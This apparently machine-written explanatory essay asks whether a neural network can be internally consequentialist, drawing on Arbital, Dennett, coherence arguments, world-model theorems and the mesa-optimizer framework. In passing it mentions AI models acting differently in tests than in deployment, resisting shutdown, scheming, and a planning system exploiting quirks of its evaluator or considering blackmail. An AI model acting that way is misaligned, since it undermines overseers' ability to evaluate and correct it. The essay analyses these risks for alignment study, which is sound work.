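# Whether a neural network can be "internally consequentialist"

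## What the question asks

A neural network is *internally consequentialist* if its internal computation selects outputs by their predicted consequences. Behaving as if it does so is not enough. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often ask whether a trained network works this way, because a system that chooses by consequences may reach an outcome by a route that nobody foresaw. They tend to treat the answer as a fact about the network's internals, like its number of layers, but it is less clear that it is that kind of fact. A network turns numbers into other numbers, and people supply the names, such as "reward" or "move left", that make some of those numbers look like goals or predictions. It is unclear how much of the property remains without those names, and whether the answer changes with the inputs a network receives and the devices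 its outputs control.

### Deciding by consequences

In ethics, consequentialism is a view about which acts are right. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the philosophy of neural networks, gives the usual formula that the ethical decision is the one with the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how act-consequentialism combines with a ranking of outcomes to yield verdicts on acts. The alignment literature uses the word to describe how a system decides, not whether it decides well or rightly. In this sense, a burglar who picks the back window because the alarm covers the front door is deciding by consequences, while a utilitarian who keeps a promise out of pure habit is not.

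The definition comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A system is consequentialist if it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. One of the entry's examples is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI system whose only aim is more paperclips. The inference that it would improve its own cognitive abilities, given the means, relies on four assumptions. The system can forecast the results of improving itself and of leaving itself alone. It forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself. It ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. And it outputs the action that it forecasts will lead to more paperclips. The last assumption is necessary because a system could contain accurate forecasts and a complete ranking and still output something unconnected with either.

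Forecasts are rarely certain, so Arbital adds that a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns a number u(o) to each outcome o, rather than just a ranking of outcomes. The standard rule is then to output the action a that maximizes the sum of P(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability that the system's forecast gives to outcome o if it takes action a.

Meeting this definition doesn't require general intelligence. On Arbital's account, a chess program that looks far ahead in the game qualifies because it outputs moves for their expected results, even though it forecasts only what happens on the board. People, by contrast, link forecasts across domains, as when someone plans to win a game to win a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car and drive it to get milk. The definition also doesn't require a particular method. A system may try out actions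 and see where they lead, or it may start from the outcome and work back to an action that would produce it.

Arbital uses the word *pseudoconsequentialist* for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose by consequences but have no explicit model and make no explicit forecasts. One example is natural selection. To a fair approximation, spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but the behavior evolved because spiders whose webs worked left more offspring, without any forecast of prey. Another example is a program that has learned Pong, the video game in which a paddle returns a ball. It may have no model of what happens if the paddle moves here rather than there, and may only repeat whatever won last time. As long as the game stays the same, it seems to move in order to win. Such systems differ visibly from ones that forecast consequences when their surroundings change. When humans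 began to use birth control, natural selection did not adjust at once, and human DNA is still the product of an environment in which sex led to children.

For a network, this distinction depends on the word "explicit", and Arbital does not say what would make a model explicit in a mass of numbers. Machines that obey or imitate people illustrate the difficulty. In *Implicit consequentialism*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine that always does what its user would have ordered. He writes that such a machine is a consequentialist whenever its user is one, but that all the reasoning about consequences takes place in the user's head. Arbital takes nearly the opposite view of imitators, holding that an AI that imitates a human who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning somewhere inside itself. Christiano does allow that his machine may also be optimizing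 internally, so the two views may be compatible. But nobody could say which view fits a given machine without being able to tell whether that internal optimization is present.

### Numbers in, numbers out

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed strength called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the answer on. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, nobody writes the weights by hand. A training algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, not what they learn".

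A very small network shows all the parts. It has two inputs, x and y, two neurons in the middle, A and B, and one output:

- A = y − x + 1, or 0 if that is negative
- B = y − x − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- output = A − B − 1

For x = 2 and y = 4, A is 3 and B is 1, so the output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The values of A and B, which change with the input, are the network's activations. The multipliers and constants, which stay fixed once training ends, are its weights. Large networks have billions of weights but are made of the same kinds of parts. Nothing in the arithmetic shows whether x is a distance, a price or a temperature. The people who connect the network to something outside it supply that meaning.

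A *label* is a meaning that a human attaches to one variable, input or output, and a *reading* gives a meaning to every inner state, input and output of a system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from weights and activations how a network produces its behaviour, know that labels can mislead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing an accurate account of a network's computations from an artifact of "human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges.

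This report needs five more terms, which the chess program can illustrate. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its output for each input, here a move for each position. Its *world model* is the part that predicts the board after a move and the replies to it. Its *evaluation* is the part that scores those future boards. The *input distribution* is the set of positions it encounters and how often each one occurs, which differs between a beginners' club and a grandmaster tournament. An *actuator* is whatever turns its output into an effect on the world, such as a robot arm that lifts the piece or a screen that shows the move to a human player who then makes it. The last term derives from Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through "effectors". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes this definition.

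In a hand-written chess program, the world model and the evaluation are separate, named pieces of code. A trained network need not be divided this way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy as "planning towards internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper notes that a single network could do this with outcomes, predictions and plans all implicit in its weights and activations. If so, someone could inspect a network that plans and find no separate component that is its world model.

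### The stepping program

A simpler case than chess will do for most of the argument. The stepping program takes two whole numbers, x and y, and outputs whichever k among −1, 0 and +1 makes |x + k − y| smallest. (The vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign.) For x = 2 and y = 4 it computes:

- k = −1: |2 − 1 − 4| = 3
- k = 0: |2 + 0 − 4| = 2
- k = +1: |2 + 1 − 4| = 1

The smallest value is 1, so the output is +1. The program appears to meet the definition of a consequentialist. It has three options. For each option k, it computes x + k, which looks like a prediction, and scores the result by its distance from y, which looks like a preference. Then it outputs the option with the best score.

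But the prediction and the preference come from a reading, and the program permits several.

| Reading | x = 2 | y = 4 | Output +1 | What x + k stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | present position | position to reach | step right | position after the step |
| Thermostat | room temperature | temperature on the dial | heat the room | temperature after the heating |
| Comparison device | one number | another number | "y is larger" | nothing outside the program |

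The same code can run three different devices. With a motor attached, it steers a walker towards position 4, and x + k is the walker's next position if the motor works. With a heater and a cooler attached, it is a thermostat, and x + k is the next temperature only if one burst of heat warms the room by exactly one degree. With a screen attached, it reports which of two numbers is larger, showing +1 for y, −1 for x and 0 for a tie. In that last case nothing moves from 2 to 4, and the device can be described without mentioning goals or predictions.

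For any whole numbers x and y, the small network with neurons A and B gives the same output as the stepping program: +1 when y is larger, −1 when x is larger and 0 when they are equal. But the network has no list of three options, and no step in it computes x + k. The question is whether anything in it still counts as predicting and scoring.

### Why an internal notion would be useful

The stepping program's policy fits in a sentence, so we can say what it will do without a theory of consequentialism. A large network's policy is far too big to list, and people have observed only a sample of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It also reports that models distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier. A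 network that can do this may behave well in every test for reasons that do not apply in deployment. Barez and colleagues present studying internal mechanisms as a possible way around this problem, but they leave open whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most.

Researchers hope to predict how a system will behave in situations where nobody has observed it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on arguments about AI risk, illustrates this with a rat that has learned to push down a bar. Saying that the rat *walks towards* the bar implies, among other things, that it will walk N steps if placed N steps away. Saying that it *pushes* the bar implies that it would not paw if the bar were absent. These descriptions cover cases that no experimenter has tried. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) record the same expectation for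 AI, that goal-directed models should adapt well to settings outside their training. Arbital traces many of the behaviours that alarm alignment researchers, such as resistance to being switched off, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domain.

Knowing that a system is consequentialist helps predict what it will do in a new situation only if one also knows what its world model contains and which outcomes its evaluation scores highly. A system with a false world model will pursue its outcome by the wrong means, and from outside it may look much like the Pong player that repeats old moves.

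A further reason to look inside is that purely behavioural definitions risk being circular. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, then behaviour becomes the marker of agency, and a good mimic counts as an agent. In the rat example, however, describing the animal as walking and pushing was justified by the predictions this gave, without anyone examining its brain. So wanting to predict does not by itself show that there is an internal fact to find.

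### Three possible answers

One answer is that the property belongs to the network alone, so anyone with the weights could in principle determine whether the network has it, regardless of where the network was running. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) takes this view, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented within it. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, reached a similar position from simulated evolution. She compared two kinds of small network that had evolved in the same environment and were equally fit. Signals ran only forwards in one kind, while the elements of the other formed an integrated set and constrained one another. She concluded that only the integrated kind forms a causally autonomous entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what it is rather than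 what it does. Her test concerns meaning for the system itself, which requires much more than selection by predicted consequences, so her conclusion resembles this answer more than it proves it.

Alternatively, the property belongs to the network together with its inputs and actuators. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that the environment partly defines its goal. To extend their example, suppose we put the same mouse in a room full of lemons. Its brain is unchanged, but it is hard to maintain that it is now looking for cheese. On this view, "is this network consequentialist?" is an incomplete question unless it specifies the network's inputs and actuators.

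The most deflationary answer is that there is no such property, only descriptions that are more or less useful. This view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which Xu and Rivera summarise as the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that one can say only how well the description fits. Rajcic and Søgaard take a similar view, holding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every verdict on a system's agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what to count as a meaningful goal. They point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description of a device whose goal is 20 degrees. They call their case purely philosophical and leave a formal proof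 to later work. Their argument about goals also starts from a system's behaviour, so a defender of the network-alone view can reply that the network's internals narrow down which goals to attribute to it in a way that behaviour cannot.

These positions differ on what happens when someone unplugs the stepping program from the motor and connects it to the screen. If being a consequentialist is a property of the network alone, the answer cannot change, because the computation is the same. If inputs and actuators also count, the program may have been a consequentialist while it drove the walker and stopped being one when it began reporting which number was larger. If there are only useful descriptions, the switch can change which description is worth using, but there is no further fact about whether the program is a consequentialist.

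## Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Consequentialism could be defined without examining a network's internals, by counting a system as consequentialist if its outputs are the best ones for reaching some outcome. Decision theorists have a precise version of this definition, in which someone maximises utility if some utility function makes each of their choices the best one available. Such a function exists for every policy, so the definition fails as a test of how a system works.

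### Every policy maximises something

For any policy, we can define a utility function U over histories, which are complete records of a system's inputs and outputs. U is 1 if every output in the history is the one the policy gives, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy always gets 1, the highest possible value, so it maximises U.

The stepping program maximises a utility function U, which is 1 if every output in the history is +1 when y is larger, −1 when x is larger and 0 when they are equal, and is 0 otherwise. At x = 2 and y = 4, outputting +1 keeps U at 1, while outputting 0 or −1 reduces it to 0. But a broken copy that always outputs 0 also maximises a utility function, one that is 1 when every output in the history is 0, and a copy that always steps away from y maximises another.

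A looser version of the construction, which awards one point for every output that matches the policy, can fail. Suppose the policy's next output would switch the device off. A system that gave a different output would lose one point but stay on and collect many more, so following the policy would no longer earn the highest total. Assigning 0 to any history with even one departure from the policy avoids this problem.

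Nobody can write down the utility function U without already having the policy, so U adds no predictions to those the policy already gives. The existence of such a function is not evidence about what happens inside the system.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used the construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which roughly show that anyone whose choices don't maximise the expected value of some utility function can end up with a worse result than they could have had for certain. On this argument, a very intelligent system would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility, and so it would pursue goals, which would make it dangerous. Shah objects that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot with its motors wired to a random number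 generator only twitches, yet it maximises the utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion but gives a good example of how hard it is to show that someone's choices are incoherent. A traveller pays to get to Paris and then pays to get home. She is back where she started with less money, but perhaps she just wanted to spend some time in Paris.

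Shah argues that the theorems alone do not show that AI systems will have goals. He thinks people have other reasons to build systems with goals, and he expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals in most cases. He also points out that a system could in principle contain an accurate model of its actions' consequences that has no effect on what it does. Someone who saw only the system's outputs would have no reason to suspect that the model was there.

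### Preferences on the inside

Grace replies that coherence is a relation between what a creature does and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines a twitching creature called Alex. An observer can always say that Alex wants this exact series of twitches. But if Alex actually has other preferences that conflict with one another, and can notice and correct the conflict, it will probably stop twitching. The observer's description would not have helped predict that.

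Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. Some preferences would make this sensible, such as a liking for agreeing to offers. But if the assistant in fact prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

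Grace's best case for an inner fact involves two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each partner is blocking the outing the other wants. Both cars stay parked, but the second will probably drive off once the argument ends.

She also objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the practical question is what is likely. Pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

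The cars show that the same past behaviour can have different causes. It is harder to say what makes something inside a machine a preference. Grace is unsure, but suggests that it depends on whether the thing tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This test still concerns behaviour, including behaviour in circumstances that may never arise. The cars differ on this test too, since one would leave if the passengers agreed on a destination. Her examples therefore show that a record of what a system has done is not enough, but not that its full policy, covering every input it could receive, would also be insufficient.

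### Goals as good predictions

According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and there is nothing more to having them. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics, as we would to a rock sliding down a hill. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the thing will work as its designers intended, as most people do with their computers. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can use the intentional stance to rule out most of its legal moves, because those moves would lose.

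The utility construction is no embarrassment to Dennett, because attributing U to the twitching robot doesn't help anyone predict its next twitch. Attributing a wish to win to the chess program does help, and takes far fewer words than listing its moves. (How much it helps depends on the inputs one tests.)

A common objection is that this makes the answer depend on the observer. Dennett imagines Martians intelligent enough to predict human society particle by particle, who would not need to think of us as believing or wanting anything. By the same reasoning, a network could be an agent to its users but not to a researcher who had worked out every step of its computation. Dennett replies that the patterns that make the intentional stance work exist in the behaviour whether or not an observer needs them. This makes his view less subjective than it first appears, but it still rests on patterns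 in what a system does.

Others object that engineers have objective criteria for building agents, so there ought to be objective criteria for recognising them too. One proposed criterion is that a system has a utility function if it contains a part we could change to make the system overcome obstacles to reach a different outcome. Dennett could answer that a system without such a part may be just as predictable. That seems right, but it suggests that he and his critics are asking about different properties.

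Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend a similar view with examples from machine learning. They are responding to the argument that AI systems will probably scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, because many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They object that this argument treats a goal as a component inside the system that explains what it does, a view they call *goal realism*. They instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way to categorise patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

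Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not behave as though it had that goal. In their example, a hospital planning system has a language model generate N plans for an operation, uses a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a large enough N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit quirks of the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to find the cunning ways to avoid lawsuits that one might predict from its objective, such as blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery.

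This is a good reason not to predict a system's behaviour from the name of its objective, but it is a weaker argument against inner facts. The hospital system generates options, predicts a consequence of each and selects by the prediction. That makes it internally consequentialist by the definition used here, and we know this because Belrose and Pope told us how it works inside. The example shows that we also need to know which options it considers and how its predictions go wrong.

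Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but most small black dots where it lives are flies, so snapping at black dots would feed it equally well. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who holds that nothing in the physical world has goals that precise. Even if Rosenberg is right, and "fly" and "black dot" are equally good names for the target, there could still be a definite answer to the separate question of whether the frog's brain predicts the result of a snap before making one.

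Belrose and Pope make their most general argument in a footnote, where they claim that an agent's goals cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible scenario. Even if goals could change in this way, they argue, the change would have no practical consequences. Grace's two cars are not a counterexample, because they behave differently in some scenarios. A counterexample would need two systems that work differently inside but do the same thing on every input.

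### A table that behaves like a planner

Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so there are 100 possible pairs. Someone runs the stepping program on each pair and records the results in a lookup table. A second device finds the current pair in the table and gives the output next to it. No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two devices.

If we interpret the stepping program as a walker, it computes where each of its three steps would lead and compares the results. The table does neither, so the program at least appears to be internally consequentialist and the table does not. Yet the intentional stance works equally well for both, and if systems that behave the same must have the same goals, these two do. So either this view of goals is wrong or having a goal is a different property from being internally consequentialist. The second seems to me a better description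 of the dispute, but it can be stated without taking sides. Dennett and the goal reductionists explain when it is useful to attribute goals, and a system can meet their conditions without predicting anything.

The difference between the devices matters in practice when someone alters them or gives them an input outside the list, so a goal reductionist can't dismiss it on the grounds that they agree on every listed input. Given x = 12 and y = 15, the program outputs +1, while the table has no entry. If an engineer edits the program to pick the k that makes |x + k − y| largest, that one edit changes its output for all 100 pairs, and the walker moves away from y. To get the same result from the table, the engineer has to rewrite every entry. Developers routinely alter trained networks, so this difference matters to them even when two networks currently behave alike.

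A system's size is also evidence of how it works. Belrose and Pope mention a network that adds four-digit numbers, which has 100 million possible input pairs. By their figures, a table of all the answers would take up roughly 179 megabytes. A table for all of chess, or for every conversation a language model could have, would be too large to build. So if a system of modest size plays well in positions nobody has seen before, it isn't a complete table. It may not be searching either, because there are many ways to compute an answer without comparing options.

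### Where the table came from

Somebody had to fill in the table, and in the example above they used the stepping program. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant turned this observation into a conjecture, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. His first attempt at defining such an architecture was a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This is close to what "internally consequentialist" means here.

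Garrabrant does not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to his conjecture, because producing one may require a search by something with an agent-like architecture. He also does not accept a program that prints every possible table, because although one of the tables will behave like a planner, picking out that table may require a planner. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention.

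Garrabrant acknowledges that the question is not well specified. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture true but uninformative. He also sees a possible conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can take any program's code and decide whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He hopes that a probabilistic version of the conjecture that takes account of a program's whole history might still work.

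The Sphex wasp shows a drawback of the clause about history. Its behaviour suits its needs in normal conditions, but it responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. One commenter asked Garrabrant whether the wasp is not an agent, or is part of a larger agent that did its search in the places where the wasp's ancestors lived. The commenter thought that a version of the conjecture could be proved if anything that carries information about the world counts as a world model and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search. Garrabrant replied that he wanted his definition to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone might not produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's.

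But natural selection doesn't predict anything, which is why Arbital calls it pseudoconsequentialist. If natural selection counts as an agent-like architecture, something can have such an architecture without predicting anything. If it doesn't count, there may be no agent-like architecture behind the wasp's behaviour, and the only way to defend the conjecture is to say that the wasp isn't agent-like enough.

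Even a true version of the conjecture would not settle whether a particular network is internally consequentialist, because we could know that a planner was somewhere in the table's history and still not know whether the table itself plans.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The strongest result connecting behaviour to internals concerns world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable and general agent can work out approximately how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

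Their proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, and that the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities.

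They also assume that the agent takes goals as inputs. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple ones, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*. The agent may also receive an either-or goal, which it achieves by completing any one of several sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ = 0 means it does as well as the best possible agent. The agent's choices must not be random.

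The proof relies mainly on either-or goals. Richens and colleagues describe a robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot looks for the engineer, it probably does so because the repair is less likely to succeed. Its choice shows which of two probabilities is larger, and a series of such choices can be used to estimate a probability's value.

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to learn this rate from a perfect robot. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals: turn left now and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than r times.

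- For r = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so the robot turns right.
- For r = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is about 62%, so the robot turns left.

From the switch between 6 and 7, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. For an agent that meets the assumptions, the theorem guarantees an estimate whose error is no larger than

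√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error bound is about 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.0065 for depth 10,001. It shrinks towards zero as n grows for any δ below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the bound set by δ for long enough goals. Rare events are an exception in practice, since a small absolute error can still be many times larger than a tiny probability.

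Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the restrictions by covering agents that choose at random and environments that the agent can only partly see. When the agent randomises, δ must be below one half, and the guarantee is weaker than for agents that do not randomise. He also shows that the agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal of a given depth, since either-or goals with two alternatives are enough.

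These theorems are not empty in the way the utility construction is, because an agent can fail to meet their assumptions. The twitching robot maximises U, but it is not good at reaching whatever states an observer names. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem is empty too, because its "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

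The result doesn't cover every system that appears to look ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action, nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from its policy. The stepping program isn't a general agent in their sense either. As a walker, it outputs +1 at x = 2 and y = 4 whether its motor works every time or one time in three, so its outputs carry no information about how reliable the motor is.

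To use the method on a trained network, an observer also needs to know what its inputs and outputs mean. Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers the world model from a policy and goals. Someone with an unlabelled network has only the policy. Before querying it, they have to decide which input numbers express a goal, which describe the current state, and what each output does.

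The method also does not locate a world model in the weights. It uses only the policy, so it would recover the same probabilities from a planner and from a lookup table with the same outputs. Richens and colleagues explicitly say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that a capable agent's activations must encode the model too, because the policy is a function of the activations. But the observer at the door got the estimate by comparing the robot's answers to several questions, and the robot only had to turn left or right to answer each one. A stored rule to turn right for r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards would have given the same answers without predicting what the door would do.

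## Search, stored answers and the cases between them

Since a planner and a stored rule can give the same answers, a definition of internal consequentialism has to depend on how a system arrives at them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

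*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) classifies a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it physically runs, not by its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; its designer searched among possible ways to hold water in. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few mistakes, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself. The paper calls a trained network that does run its own search a *mesa-optimizer*.

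This definition differs from "internally consequentialist" in two ways. The score doesn't have to depend on a predicted consequence, so a program that rearranges letters until they spell a word is an optimizer even though it predicts nothing. The definition also requires search, whereas Arbital's also covers a system that starts from an outcome and works back to an action.

### Three versions of the stepping program

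Suppose again that x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Three devices give the same output for every pair:

- The *scoring version* is the original program, which computes |x + k − y| for each k and picks the smallest.
- The *sign version* subtracts x from y, and outputs +1 if the result is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.
- The *table version* is the lookup table of all 100 pairs.

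The scoring version is an optimizer, with a small distance counting as a high score.

The sign version doesn't list options or score them. At x = 2 and y = 4, it computes y − x = 2 and outputs +1 because 2 is positive, without scoring 0 or −1. So it is not an optimizer, but it could still be a consequentialist in Arbital's broader sense if it works back from the remaining distance to the step it needs. A heating controller can work back in this way. If each burst of heat warms a room by 2 degrees, the room is at 14 and the dial is at 20, the controller divides 6 by 2 and runs three bursts. It doesn't compare alternatives, but it does use a fact about how much each burst will warm the room.

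The sign version doesn't include the length of a step, so an engineer who changes that length has nothing in it to correct. Suppose she gives the walker longer legs, so that each step covers three places. In the scoring version, she can replace x + k with x + 3k, and at x = 2 and y = 3 the walker will correctly stay where it is, because a step would take it to 5. The sign version would move it to 5, then back to 2, and so on forever.

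Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output for each input separately, as the table version does, will never be a mesa-optimizer. That seems right, but their definition doesn't quite guarantee it. Suppose the table version finds its entry by checking each pair in turn against x and y. It is then searching through stored outputs for the one that scores highest on an explicit test, namely whether the pair next to it matches the input. The natural way to exclude this case is to say that the test concerns the input, not the output's effects. But then the definition depends on what the objective is about, as well as on whether there is one.

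### What "explicitly represented" excludes

The definition of an explicit objective has to be broader than a formula that a person could read in the code, because no trained network has one. It also has to require more than an objective that can be recovered from what the system does, because even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one in that sense, as Hubinger and colleagues accept.

One candidate is that the system computes a score for each option, and that changing a score can change which option it outputs. At x = 2 and y = 4, the scoring version gives −1, 0 and +1 scores of 3, 2 and 1, and it outputs +1, which has the lowest score. If an engineer adds 5 to that score, the output switches to 0. The sign and table versions have no scores to alter.

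The small network from the start of this discussion is a harder case. Its neurons A and B compute y − x + 1 and y − x − 1 (or 0 if the result is negative), and its output is A − B − 1. When y is larger than x, A equals the distance that would remain after a step of −1, and B equals the distance after a step of +1. At x = 2 and y = 4, A is 3 and B is 1, as in the scoring version. A researcher who recorded the activations on such inputs could reasonably conclude that the network scores two of its three options.

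But if she adds 5 to B, the output becomes 3 − 6 − 1 = −4, which is not one of the options. The network subtracts these numbers rather than using them to choose between steps. The match also disappears when y is smaller than x, since A and B are then both 0. So a number inside a network can equal a score even if the network doesn't use it to compare options.

An objective also doesn't have to be stored in the weights. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a system whose preferences come mainly from its prompt. In one conversation it works to get a user to a meeting on time, and in another it investigates a scientific question. The stepping program is similar, because its code minimises the distance to a position that is supplied with each input. If whether an objective is explicit depends on how the system uses its scores, the objective's source doesn't matter.

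### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues give an argument for when search is worth learning. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose that training supplies P bits, that the network will face N situations which each need a different policy, and that it costs f(x) bits of training to produce a network that can do x bits of search in each situation. The rest of the training effort is spread over all N situations, so the total for each one is

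(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and learning a 10-bit search uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits if the network learns no search and 60 if it does, so storing answers is better. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it. In this example, search is better when there are more than 50 situations.

They call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy, so nothing the network learns for one helps with another. If stored knowledge carries over between situations, search has less of an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training that favours short descriptions to encourage search, since a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. They expect training that favours fast answers to discourage search.

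They said tic-tac-toe needs only simple rules. Chess has far too many positions for that, and they thought a network trained to play it well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation.

### Chess with and without search

Traditional chess programs search many sequences of moves and score the resulting positions with rules that people wrote. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked this way, as did early versions of the open-source program Stockfish. In AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero, a neural network learns to rate the legal moves and estimate who will win, and a hand-written program uses these numbers to decide which branches of the game to explore. All these programs are optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. This is easy to tell because people wrote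 the search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play without this search. Stockfish provided the training data by scoring about 15 billion moves, which would have taken a single copy roughly 8,864 days. They then built three kinds of player:

- One network names the best move directly.
- Another estimates the chance of winning from a position. A short program plays out each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position and picks the position that is worst for the opponent.
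- The third estimates the chance of winning after a given move. A short program runs it on every legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

The best results came from scoring moves. The largest network that did this, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.) Only 1.33% of the starting positions in its test puzzles had appeared in training, so it had not simply memorised its answers.

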